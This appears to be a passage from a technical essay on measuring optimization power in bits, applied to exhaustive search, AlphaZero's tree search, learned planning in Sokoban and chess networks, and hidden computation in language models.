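The 20 bits alone don't determine the number of tests, which also depends on what feedback the lock gave. Under blind sampling, the number can be estimated from the bits, because *k* bits then take on the order of 2^*k* draws.

### Power and effort

In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008), posted shortly before *Measuring Optimization Power*, Tim Tyler objected that the log-fraction measure ignores the number of trials, the time and the resources used. By that measure, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search.

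Shane Legg added that a tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if the space slopes towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead elsewhere. Another commenter gave the example of minimizing the length of a vector. A random point in a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1 has a 0.001¹⁰⁰ chance of lying within 0.001 of the centre, so getting that close is worth about 997 bits. A program that halves its distance from the centre at each step gets there in ten steps. Legg concluded that a very simple program on modest hardware could get an enormous score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

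Yudkowsky replied that people were confusing difficulty, optimization power and intelligence. The difficulty of a problem is how much mental effort it seems to need, which depends on who is solving it. Optimization power is how improbable the result is. Intelligence is how efficiently a system uses its resources to get such results. A person who loses their limbs has less power to shape the world but is no less intelligent, and if they can still get what they want, they must be very intelligent.

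A later commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* called the two quantities *power* and *effort*. An observer can see a system's power from its effects without knowing how the system works. Effort depends on the search algorithm, and measuring it is a problem similar to counting the steps in a computation.

Legg's objection succeeds against the original wording, since Yudkowsky offered the bits as a way to quantify "the power of a mind or mindlike process". It doesn't show that the bits are a bad measure of results, because the lock ends up open whether the thief needed 20 tests or a million.

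Effort does affect power when time is limited. In the comments on *How to measure optimisation power*, Tyler's critics argued that the score already accounts for the resources a system uses, because a system that runs out of time achieves nothing. A thief who tests one complete setting per second has a 0.06% chance of opening the lock in ten minutes, and so scores about 0.01 bits on average. A thief who can test switches individually at the same speed opens it in 20 seconds and scores all 20 bits.

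Tyler's side answered that exhaustive search then gets one score if it runs for ten minutes and another if it runs for ten years. The reply was that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and available power, and not to an algorithm in the abstract. That makes the score well defined, but someone still has to decide what counts as part of the system. A commenter under *Optimization* imagined two identical computers locked underground on the Moon, only one of which has enough energy to get out. If the energy counts as part of the system, the computer with enough energy is more powerful; otherwise, the same machine has two different scores.

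A whole system's score is also weak evidence of how it would do on other problems. One commenter compared subtraction with finding values that make a logical formula true, a problem for which nobody knows a generally fast method. One can choose a case of each so that a random guess is equally likely to be right in both. Solving either case then earns the same number of bits, even though a pocket calculator can do only the subtraction.

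### Dividing by the cost

Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. Memory and processing speed then count as resources used rather than signs of intelligence. He considers evolution stupid by human standards because it needed millions of species and a global ecosystem to produce its designs.

The ranking depends on which resource one divides by. In a comment under *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, a repost by MinibearRex (2012), Richard Kennaway asked whether the unit should be bits per second, but pointed out that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold doesn't make it intelligent. A machine that tests a million complete settings per second opens the 20-switch lock in about a second, or 20 bits per second. A person who tests one switch per second gets only 1 bit per second, but gets 1 bit per test, compared with the machine's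 0.00002 bits per test.

The ratio can also change with the amount of searching. Best-of-4 selection has a KL divergence of 0.92 bits, or 0.23 bits per sample, while best-of-1,000 has 8.52 bits, or less than 0.01 per sample, even though the procedure is equally sophisticated in both cases. METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, discusses the same problem in its field. If a system's score keeps rising as it uses more resources, its score at one fixed level of resources isn't a satisfactory metric, and reporting the marginal return can be more useful.

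The best way to express the return depends on how bits grow with effort. With best-of-*n*, going from one sample to two adds only 0.28 bits, but from eight samples upwards each doubling adds between 0.9 and 1 bit, so bits per doubling describes larger searches well. For the thief who tests switches one at a time, doubling the tests doubles the bits. Economists call this an *elasticity* of 1, meaning that a 1% increase in effort gives a 1% increase in output.

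### Information per test

Testing one switch gives 1 bit of information, because both answers are equally likely. The first test of a complete setting gives only about 0.00002 bits on average, because it is almost certain to fail.

Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, prove a limit on success that depends on this information. If the best solution could be any of *N* roughly equally likely candidates, and the search has gained *I* bits of information about which one it is, then

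chance of finding the best solution ≤ (*I* + 1) / log₂ *N*

A 90% chance of success requires at least 17 bits of information for the 20-switch lock and 35 bits for a 40-switch lock. The thief who hears each switch click needs about twice as many tests for the larger lock, while the thief who tests complete settings needs about a million times as many. As the search space grows, a search can keep its success rate only by running more tests or learning more from each one.

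A searcher can have enough information to satisfy the bound and still be unlikely to succeed. After testing ten of the 20 switches, the thief has 10 bits, and the bound allows a 55% chance of success, but the thief has only a 0.1% chance of guessing the remaining ten switches correctly. Someone who has tested half of all complete settings has about the same information, 10.5 bits, but a 50% chance of having already opened the lock.

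Astorga and colleagues also measured how efficiently a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, searches when it builds solutions step by step to problems such as packing a knapsack or assigning people to roles. They summarized each search by its *effective branching factor*, which is 15 if each unit of budget has a 1 in 15 chance of finding a near-optimal solution. To improve the search, they tested discarding moves that break the rules and merging differently worded replies that describe the same move.

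| Search method | With both improvements | Merging only | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | 15.0 | 25.7 | 25.3 |
| Beam search | 13.0 | 53.1 | 82.9 |

Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly explores promising lines of play, and beam search keeps only the best few partial solutions at each step. For beam search, the two improvements together made each unit of budget about six times as likely to succeed, a gain of 2.7 bits. For tree search, the gain was about 0.7 bits, and merging on its own made no clear difference. Astorga and colleagues call these figures descriptive. They calculated them from success rates, so the figures aren't an independent test of the theorem.

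The comparison with an ordinary solver also shows that effort has no single unit. The solver, which works through the possibilities systematically, had an effective branching factor of about 500 and needed far more candidates than the language model. It still finished sooner, because it took much less time on each candidate than a language model takes to write a step.

### What one observed bit can unlock

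Information can also add far more bits to the result than it contains. For example, a panel has ten lamps, each with its own switch, and a hidden coin determines whether all the lamps follow their switches or all do the opposite. An operator wants one particular pattern of lamps, which random settings produce one time in 1,024.

If the operator sees the coin, they always get the pattern, for a score of 10 bits. If they don't, they get the pattern half the time and its exact opposite the other half. When only that pattern is acceptable, the average log-fraction is 5 bits. Observing a single bit therefore adds 5 bits to the result, and with 1,000 lamps it would add 500.

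The KL divergence from random settings is already 9 bits when the operator doesn't see the coin, because the operator has narrowed 1,024 equally likely patterns to two. Seeing the coin adds exactly 1 bit, for a total of 10. The log-fraction measure gives a different answer because it doesn't count reliably producing either the right pattern or its opposite as an achievement.

Even in KL, knowing a 50-bit password can make a difference of about a million bits. Suppose a machine carries out a million-bit instruction only if the operator also enters the password, and otherwise does nothing. An operator who knows the password can guarantee a result that random inputs would produce one time in 2^1,000,050, which is a KL of 1,000,050 bits. An operator who has to guess it almost always gets nothing, as random inputs do, so the KL is about a billionth of a bit.

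The data processing inequality explains where these bits come from. Its earlier form, in which outcomes can't diverge by more bits than actions do, assumed that an action has the same consequences under both policies. That fails when the operator can match the action to a hidden state of the world. The repair is to treat the action and the hidden state as a pair. If the base policy acts without knowing the state, the KL of the pair is the KL of the actions plus the *mutual information*, the number of bits that the actions carry about the state. The outcome depends only on the pair, so

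KL(outcomes) ≤ KL(actions) + mutual information

This gives 9 + 1 = 10 bits for the lamps and 1,000,000 + 50 bits for the password. The operator who has to guess the password still types a carefully chosen instruction, so their actions diverge from random ones by a million bits, but nearly all of those bits are lost before they reach the outcome. Knowing the password adds only 50 bits directly, but it also keeps the other million from being lost.

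*Do-Divergence* uses a base in which the system takes the same mixture of actions but without regard to what it observed, so only the information counts. The actions then have a KL of zero, and the outcomes can diverge from the base by at most the mutual information. Its example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that watches gas molecules and works a door so that they all collect on one side of a container. With *n* molecules, the result diverges by about *n* bits from the result of making the same door movements blindly, so the demon's actions must carry at least *n* bits of information about the molecules.

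### Tree search with an explicit base policy

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), makes it possible to measure search against a known starting point. A policy network looks at the position and gives every legal move a probability. The program then runs many simulations, each of which follows one line of play a little further, while a value network judges the positions it reaches. At each position, a simulation takes the move with the highest value of

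*Q*(*a*) + *c* · π(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the current estimate of how good move *a* is, π(*a*) is the policy network's probability for it, and *n*(*a*) is how often earlier simulations have taken it. *N* is the total number of visits to all the moves, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the simulations have rarely taken. When the search ends, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability of being played. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards these shares, so the next search starts from better probabilities.

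DeepMind's researchers designed this formula by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the visit shares approximate the policy *y* that maximizes

average *Q* under *y* − λ · KL(π ‖ *y*)

The weight λ is *c*√*N* / (*N* + *A*), where *N* is the number of simulations and *A* is the number of legal moves. In a long search, λ shrinks roughly as 1/√*N*, so more simulations let the search depart further from the network's proposals.

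To find the best *y*, consider moving a little probability from one move to another. At the maximum this can't help, so the gain from extra probability, *Q*(*a*) + λ · π(*a*)/*y*(*a*), must be the same for every move. Calling this common value α gives

*y*(*a*) = λ · π(*a*) / (α − *Q*(*a*))

AlphaZero's formula is the same expression for the gain, except that it uses visit shares in place of *y* and counts one extra visit for each move to avoid dividing by zero. Each simulation therefore adds a visit to the move that currently raises the objective fastest.

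The KL divergence here has the base policy first, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback puts the new policy first, which gives the familiar exponential reweighting as the solution. With the base first, the penalty becomes infinite if the new policy rules out a move that the network might propose, so the exact solution always gives such moves some probability. Not every tree search involves KL. Grill and colleagues found that UCT, an older selection rule, approximates a similar problem with a different measure of distance.

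Suppose there are 30 legal moves, and the network gives the best one a probability of 0.1. Search raises this to 0.9 and cuts the probability of every other move to a ninth of what it was. The KL of the searched policy from the network's policy is 0.9 · log₂ 9 − 0.1 · log₂ 9 ≈ 2.5 bits.

The number of simulations depends on how much better the move is. If its estimated value is 0.5 higher than that of every other move, the estimates stay fixed and *c* is 1, the exact solution gives

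| Probability of the best move | Simulations | KL(searched ‖ network), bits | KL(network ‖ searched), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 250 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| 0.99 | 32,000 | 3.21 | 5.51 |
| 0.999 | 3.2 million | 3.31 | 8.50 |

Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 takes a hundred times as many simulations but adds only a tenth of a bit to the KL divergence in the usual direction, which can never exceed log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. In the other direction, the divergence grows without limit as the probability approaches 1, so a penalty based on it strongly discourages near-certainty.

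In a short search, AlphaZero's visit shares only roughly match this solution. After 250 simulations, the exact solution gives each of the other 29 moves a probability of about 0.3% on average, which is less than one visit. Grill and colleagues add that after a simulation finds a promising line, the visit shares may take many more simulations to reflect it. They changed the algorithm to use the exact solution. On a simulated running task, the original method's score depended heavily on the number of simulations, while the modified version did consistently well. The bits a search adds can therefore depend on how a program converts its findings into probabilities, as well as on how many simulations it runs.

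### Moving the bits into the network

Suppose training now succeeds completely, and the network itself gives the best move a probability of 0.9. The program can switch off the search and play exactly as before. If the other 29 moves are equally likely, the bits divide as follows:

| | Search, bits | Network, bits | Total against random legal moves, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with search | 2.54 | 1.42 | 3.95 |
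| After training, without search | 0 | 3.95 | 3.95 |

The search column is the KL divergence of the program's play from the network's proposals. The network column is the log ratio of the network's probabilities to those under random play, averaged over the moves the program plays. The two columns add up to the total, apart from rounding. The best move is worth log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits against a random legal move, both before and after training. Against the network's proposals, its value falls from 3.3 bits before training to 0.15 after.

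This is *amortization*, which means training a system to produce directly the answers that a search would otherwise find each time. After the initial training, the program runs the network once per move instead of running hundreds of simulations. Whether this reduces total computation depends on how often the trained network is used.

AlphaZero goes on searching after each round of training. Another 250 simulations that start from the new network raise the best move's probability from 0.9 to about 0.99 in the exact solution. This second search uses as many simulations as the first but adds only 0.10 bits. A single search from the original network would need 32,000 simulations to reach the same probability, compared with 500 for the two short searches. This comparison leaves out the computation used for training and assumes that the network learns the position perfectly.

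*Direct optimization* means searching for an answer when the question is asked, and *amortized optimization* means using a learned function to supply it. AlphaZero combines the two, and KL divergence from its current network measures only the direct part. Measuring what training has contributed requires a base that doesn't include training, such as the untrained network or random legal moves.

### Training or run time?

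In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the second part of their 2019 work on learned optimization, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues ask when training would produce a system that does its own searching. They measure optimization power in bits, the number of times an optimizer can halve the space of possible policies. Training can use its bits to tune the system's responses directly or to make the system able to search at run time.

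Their model has *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has *P* bits to spend, and building a system that can apply *x* bits of search in any situation costs *f*(*x*) of them. The rest goes into tuning, which has to be spread over all the situations, while run-time search can concentrate on the one at hand. Each situation therefore receives

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x* bits

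Adding another bit of run-time search is worthwhile if it takes fewer than *N* bits of training. Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each bit of search ability takes 100 bits of training. Using all of *P* for search provides 10 bits in each situation, however many there are. Tuning alone provides 100 bits for each situation if there are 10, but only 1 bit for each if there are 1,000.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this is why simple rules are enough for tic-tac-toe, while the best programs for chess, Go and shogi in 2019 searched during play. They see the same pattern in evolution, where plants could develop only simple policies for a varied world, but some animals developed nervous systems that work out what to do as situations arise.

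Two assumptions of this toy model matter here. The first is that the power of training is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. That holds only if each step adds about the same number of bits, but in the chess example the first 250 simulations added 25 times as many bits as the next 250. The second is that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. A chess network can often apply what it learned from one position to similar ones, so training achieves more with its bits than the formula implies.

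Whether training produces a searcher depends on the kinds of program it favours as well as the number of situations. Listing every turn in a long maze takes many bits, but a program that can search any maze may be quite short. A training process that favours short programs might therefore produce a searcher even if it only sees one maze. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to make a searcher less likely, because it favours working out the answers in advance.

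A searching system and an amortized one can behave identically on familiar problems and still differ on new ones. If the trained chess network is given a kind of position that its training didn't cover, its probability for the best move may drop back to 0.1. A program that plays directly from the network's output then usually misses the move. If a program still searches and its value estimates remain good, it can raise the probability to 0.9, and the search again adds 2.5 bits.

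## Can the bits be measured when the search is hidden inside a trained network?

We could calculate the bits that search added in the chess example because AlphaZero's policy network gives a probability for every move before the search begins. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same basic design, uses a similar measure in training games. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that the program stops searching a position once further visits change its distribution over moves too little, as measured by KL divergence per visit.

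A search that takes place between a network's input and its output provides no such list. The network turns a position into numerical activations, layer by layer, and produces one set of move probabilities at the end. Each of the three measures then lacks something:

| What is missing | What the gap rules out | What an observer can still calculate |
|---|---|---|
| A base policy that describes the same network without its search | The log-fraction and the KL divergence, as measures of the search | Both, against an outside base such as random legal moves |
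| The ranking that the network uses | The log-fraction by the network's own standards | The log-fraction by the observer's ranking, and the KL |
| A countable set of independent candidates | The best-of-*n* figure | The other two measures, if someone supplies a base |

The figures in the right-hand column are for the whole network, so they combine the effects of its stored knowledge and any search it performs. To separate the two, researchers need a way to approximate the network without its search, and the studies of learned planning provide several.

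### More thinking time in Sokoban

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, without giving it a search procedure. For each move, the network runs the same three layers three times, for nine layers of computation in sequence. It solved more levels when the researchers showed it the opening position several times before letting it move. These extra rounds are known as *thinking steps*.

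Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) trained a network of the same design and report that six thinking steps raise its success rate by 4.7%, while more than 16 lower it slightly. Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) likewise found that their agent solved more medium and hard levels when given up to five thinking steps.

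The same network with no thinking steps can serve as the base, and the bits can then be calculated from the two success rates. If six thinking steps raise the share of solved levels from 70% to 74.7%, the active information is log₂(74.7/70) = 0.09 bits. For comparison, the median training level takes 30 moves, and always playing one particular 30-move solution diverges by 60 bits from choosing among the four directions at random.

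The figure is only 0.09 bits partly because the base network already does a lot of computation. It runs nine layers per move and gains more computing time by walking in circles without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues followed its plan with a *probe*, a simple model trained to predict from the activations where each box will go. The probe's accuracy improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during these loops and by 0.60 at comparable moments outside them. When the researchers forced six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared, so the extra steps partly replaced computation that the base network would have done anyway.

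One could weaken the base by running the three layers for only one or two rounds per move instead of three. But those rounds also process the board and turn the plan into a move, and training used only the third round's output. A poor move after one round might mean the network had a good plan but hadn't yet converted it into a move.

The overall success rate also doesn't show how the gain differs between levels. Suppose that without thinking steps, a network always solves 70 of 100 levels and never solves the other 30, and that with them it solves 5 more. The rise in the success rate from 70% to 75% is a gain of about 0.1 bits. Measured on each level separately, the gain is 0 bits for the first 70 levels and infinite for the 5 new ones, because their base probability was zero.

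The move probabilities avoid these infinities. Someone could calculate the KL divergence between the network's probabilities for the four directions after six thinking steps and those after none. But the divergence would also be positive if the network had only switched between two equally good routes.

### An earlier checkpoint, or a network with parts removed

The KL divergence of a trained network from a copy saved early in training measures everything training has contributed since then, rather than search alone. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much eight thinking steps helped at different stages of training. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, while the network was still learning the game. A copy from before that point therefore lacks much of the network's later skill as well as its planning.

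Later in training, by contrast, the benefit from extra thinking on medium levels slowly shrank. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network was getting better at judging when to think. Two late checkpoints can then differ by many bits even though the newer one gains less from extra thinking.

Disabling the part of the network suspected of planning is more selective. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found where the Sokoban network stores its plan. Its memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. They classed 59 of these as *path channels*, in which a high number on a square means a box or the agent will later leave that square in a certain direction. They then erased the information some channels had carried over from earlier moves, but let the network recompute those channels from the latest view of the board.

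The last column of the next table is hypothetical and is based on the assumptions that the intact network solves 75% of levels and that the reported drops are in percentage points.

| Channels with erased memory | Fall in solve rate | Active information of the intact network, bits |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% | 2.11 |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% | 1.15 |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% | 0.22 |

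The comparison between the two groups of 37 shows that the damage doesn't depend only on how many channels the researchers disturbed. These results are probably the best candidates for a figure in bits in the Sokoban studies. But the experiment removes the memory of a plan however the network arrived at it, so a network that recognized the right plan without searching and stored it in the same channels would be impaired in the same way.

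### What would count as a candidate?

The 2025 study also explains how the Sokoban network builds its plan. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets, then extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from each box and backwards from each target. When a path runs into a wall or other obstacle, the obstacle produces negative values that spread back along the path and erase its last few squares, so that another path can grow. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

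This is a form of search, but it doesn't generate a list of plans. Suppose two routes for a box share their first six squares and split for the last four. The network stores the shared part once, so an observer could count two plans, one plan with two endings, or fourteen separately marked squares. Counting two candidates gives a best-of-2 KL of 0.28 bits, and counting fourteen gives a best-of-14 KL of 2.5 bits, but both figures assume that the candidates are independent draws. They aren't independent here, because both routes start from the same box and the marks inhibit each other.

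In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value and couldn't find one. The thinking time a level needed also didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search program, had to examine. They conclude with low confidence that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. Treating the strength of the competing marks as the network's ranking wouldn't show how good a plan is, because the strongest path would win by definition.

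Some effective methods work without searching through candidates. The 2022 forum post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* describes a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, and its discussion gives Gauss–Jordan elimination as a counterexample. This method solves several linear equations at once by computing the answer directly. If ten unknowns are each a digit from 0 to 9, the one correct solution is worth 33 bits relative to choosing the digits at random. But counting candidates gives zero bits, because the method considers only one and log 1 is zero.

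The post's author applies this to a network that takes five steps of gradient descent through a space with a billion dimensions and then acts. The search would supply only a tiny fraction of the optimization, and whatever set up the starting point and the error signal would supply the rest. In the same discussion, John Wentworth rejected the post's definition of search. He defines a search process as one that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it, and he considers listing possible actions just one very inefficient way to do so. He thinks more advanced methods rely relatively little on such lists, and points out that people working on a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Neither definition helps determine *n*, because a strong network may hardly search in the post's sense and may search very well in Wentworth's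 sense with few candidates.

An observer can't infer the number of steps from performance either. A commenter under *Clarifying mesa-optimization* cites an experiment in which a 12-layer transformer learned from a few examples in its prompt about as well as a small network trained on the same examples with 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Twelve layers can't carry out 5,000 such steps one after another, so the transformer must have reached a similar result with fewer sequential steps.

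### Reading the answer early in a chess network

Leela's policy network plays strong chess without outside search, and in 2024 Jenner, Kapur and colleagues reported that it looks ahead internally. As Sandmann and colleagues describe the work, the researchers altered a position slightly, for example by removing a piece, and copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered position into the network's processing of the original. In puzzles with a single winning line, the network's choice of move depended unusually strongly on the activations for the square the player would move to next, after the opponent's reply. A probe could also predict that later move from the activations. Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) identified further parts of the network that carry such information.

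Sandmann and colleagues studied how the chosen move develops through the network's 15 layers. They switched off everything after a given layer and let the output stage turn the activations at that point into move probabilities. Each layer thus yields a complete policy, and they played these policies against each other:

| Layers in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, only the encoded position | 351 |
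| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1,082 |
| 14 | 1,670 |
| All 15 | 2,268 |

The policy read from an early layer seems like a natural base, since it resembles a first impression. One could calculate the KL of the final policy from it for each position. Sandmann and colleagues plot a related quantity, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which averages the KL of each policy from an equal mixture of the two and never exceeds 1 bit. Over 10,000 positions, its median stays high until the last few layers.

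But cutting the network short removes chess knowledge as well as look-ahead. Policies read from early layers tend to favour greedy captures, and even after 11 layers the policy plays like a beginner. Information about the later move reaches the square of the first move at around the twelfth layer, roughly where playing strength also begins to climb steeply. No layer has all of the knowledge and none of the look-ahead, so the KL divergence from any layer's policy includes the effects of both.

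Comparing only the first and last readings can also miss a search. Suppose the winning move has a probability of 10% after six layers, 90% after twelve and 10% at the end, with the rest going to one other move. The KL divergence between the middle policy and either of the others is 2.5 bits, but between the first and the last it is zero.

Sandmann and colleagues studied what they call *forgotten puzzles*, which an intermediate layer's policy solves but the final output doesn't. Using the same strict selection of puzzles as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. Look-ahead worked almost as usual in the forgotten puzzles. A probe still predicted the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in solved puzzles.

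The correct move was usually a forcing one, often a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move. When the researchers adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjustment raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, a gain of 0.06 bits of active information. The adjustment added no look-ahead, so success can change by a measurable number of bits even when the search may not have changed.

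### Cutting a single connection

The chess work also allows a base defined by a much smaller change than removing a whole layer. One component of the network passes information from the square of the player's next move to the square of the current one. It contains 4,096 connections, one for each pair of squares. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, setting the connection between those two squares to zero had a larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together.

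In one mate-in-two puzzle, the cut lowers the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. With the cut network as the base, the log ratio for that move is log₂ 5.8 = 2.5 bits. The KL over all moves is at least

0.058 · log₂(0.058/0.010) + 0.942 · log₂(0.942/0.990) ≈ 0.08 bits

This calculation treats all the other moves as one, which can only lower the KL. The 0.08 bits measure what this connection contributes to the output in this position, but not the contribution of the look-ahead as a whole, because other components carry some of the same information and may partly make up for the loss. If two connections each carry all of the information, cutting either one alone changes nothing, and the separate effects add up to zero.

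### Which ranking belongs to the network?

Leela has a second output, the value head, which estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss. These estimates could serve as a source for the network's own ranking, but they can favor a different move from the policy. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy prefers.

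Two rankings inside one network can give different scores to the same choice. Suppose the policy picks its top-ranked move from 30 legal moves, and the value head ranks that move fifth. Relative to a random legal move, the choice is worth log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits by the policy's ranking and log₂(30/5) = 2.6 bits by the value head's. When the policy plays alone, the value head doesn't select the move, so there is little reason to call its ranking the true one. A weakness of the policy's ranking is that its top choice always gets the maximum score.

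*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that doesn't require knowing how the system ranks outcomes. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness* measures how much better an observer can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it pursues some goal than by assuming every action is equally likely.

For a given utility function, the observer considers, at each level of expected utility, the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. These are the exponentially reweighted policies that arise from KL penalties, here with a uniform base. The observer picks the policy that best predicts the actions the system actually takes. The score is the log ratio of that policy's probabilities to the uniform ones, averaged over those actions.

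Suppose a panel has four buttons. Two turn on a red lamp, two turn on a green lamp, and a system always presses the same red-lamp button. If its goal is to turn on the red lamp, the most random policy that always succeeds presses each red-lamp button half the time. That policy gives the observed press a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/4 under a uniform guess, so the score is 1 bit. If the goal is to press that particular button, the score is 2 bits. If the goal concerns a lamp in another building that the buttons don't control, every policy does equally well, so the most random one is uniform and the score is 0.

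An observer who doesn't know the utility function can calculate the score for each function in a chosen class and take the highest, or specify only the variables that the goal might concern, such as the colour of the lamp. The score depends heavily on the class. If the class includes every possible preference about which button goes down, a machine that has jammed on one button gets the full 2 bits, because the observer is in effect choosing the ranking after seeing the result. Fixing the class in advance and testing it on new situations reduces this problem.

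The method deals with the unknown goal but doesn't detect internal search, because the score depends only on the probabilities of actions in each situation. A tree-search program and a lookup table that stores the same moves get identical scores. If someone trained AlphaZero's network to reproduce the results of its search and then switched the search off, the score would not change.

### A language model that answers at once

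Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The same model's answer without that text is an attractive base because anyone with access to the model can obtain it. If a model gives a certain answer 45% of the time when it replies immediately and 90% of the time after reasoning, the log ratio for that answer is 1 bit.

The comparison should cover only the final answers, because the reasoning text may contain hundreds of tokens that the immediate reply would never include, and a KL divergence over the whole text would mostly measure those. To estimate the probability of an answer after reasoning, a researcher has to sample many chains of reasoning and count how often each answer comes up.

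A model that answers immediately still does hidden computation, though. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition maths problems without any reasoning. It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt included irrelevant filler before the answer, such as a row of numbers. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. Earlier studies had found no such benefit in models released before 2024.

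The filler adds log₂(51/45) = 0.18 bits of active information, although it contains nothing about the problem. It presumably helps because the network processes every token and can therefore do more computation. A recent model's immediate answer may already use computation that the base was supposed to exclude, in which case the measured contribution of reasoning is too small. On these problems, reasoning could add at most 1.15 bits to the immediate answers without filler and 0.97 bits to those with it.

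The comparison can also overstate the contribution of search. Written reasoning also lets a model recall facts, keep track of intermediate results and catch arithmetic errors, so removing the text removes more than the search. A model that follows a fixed recipe for long multiplication may gain many bits from writing down the steps, even though it considers no alternatives.

### How many bits can one token add?

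The text a language model writes might offer a way to bound hidden search. According to a 2026 argument, each token can add only about ten bits of optimization, and it is doubtful whether the bits from successive tokens add up. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* gives a similar number, at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits per token for a vocabulary of about 100,000.

The 16.6-bit limit on KL applies only if the base distribution makes all tokens equally likely. A token with a base probability of one in a million can add 20 bits.

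By the chain rule, the KL divergence of a whole reply is the sum of the divergences contributed by its tokens. If each token in a 500-token reply contributes 10 bits, the reply diverges from the base distribution by 5,000 bits. However, it need not show 5,000 bits of optimization under anyone's preference ranking, because many of the token choices may affect only the wording.

The argument is weakest as a limit on how much a network can search, because the bits in an answer don't measure the effort spent finding it, as with the 20-switch lock. A chess move written as one token is worth the same number of bits whether the network compared two positions or a million to find it.

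A transformer can also draw on memory other than the token, because it has access to the activations it computed at earlier positions in the text, which consist of thousands of numbers per layer. Activations from one layer are available only to higher layers, so in a model with 100 layers, a chain of calculations that never passes through a written token can have at most about 100 steps, however long the text is. To continue beyond that, the model must write a token and read it back in at the bottom layer.

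One token can therefore carry at most 16.6 bits from the top of the network back to the bottom. This limits long sequential searches that rely on few written tokens, but not the number of possibilities a network can evaluate in parallel in a single pass.

### Bits on the map and bits in the maze

Even with a perfect view of a network's internal search, we would have to measure separately how selective the search is by its own evaluator and how much it changes what happens in the world. The two differed in the best-of-1,000 example, where a flawed evaluator picked a winner that measured 10.7 bits by its score but 4.2 by its true value. If a network plans with a wrong model of its surroundings, nearly all of the bits measured by its evaluator can be lost in the actual outcome.

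Suppose a robot has to get through a maze with ten junctions. It turns left or right at each, and only one of the 1,024 routes leads to the exit. The robot carries a map, searches it for the route to the exit, and follows that route. Measured on the map, the result is always 10 bits. Now suppose the map has errors, and shows the correct turn at each junction only with a certain probability, independently of the other junctions. The next table compares many such robots, each with its own faulty map, with robots that turn at random.

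| Chance that the map is right at a junction | Selection on the map, bits | KL of the turns, bits | Chance of reaching the exit | KL of the outcome, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.31 | 35% | 2.55 |
| 70% | 10 | 1.19 | 2.8% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |

The robots search equally hard in every row. With a map that is right 70% of the time, well above chance, the outcome differs from that of random turning by a tenth of a bit. With a worthless map, the 10 bits of selection have no effect on how often robots reach the exit.

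The data processing inequality implies that bits of optimization can be lost between the turns and the outcome but not gained. If robots reach the exit often enough to give a KL divergence of 2.55 bits, their turns must diverge from random ones by at least that much. An observer who sees only the outcomes can therefore put a lower bound on the bits in the turns, provided that the maze responds only to the turns and the robots can't see the maze and adapt to it.

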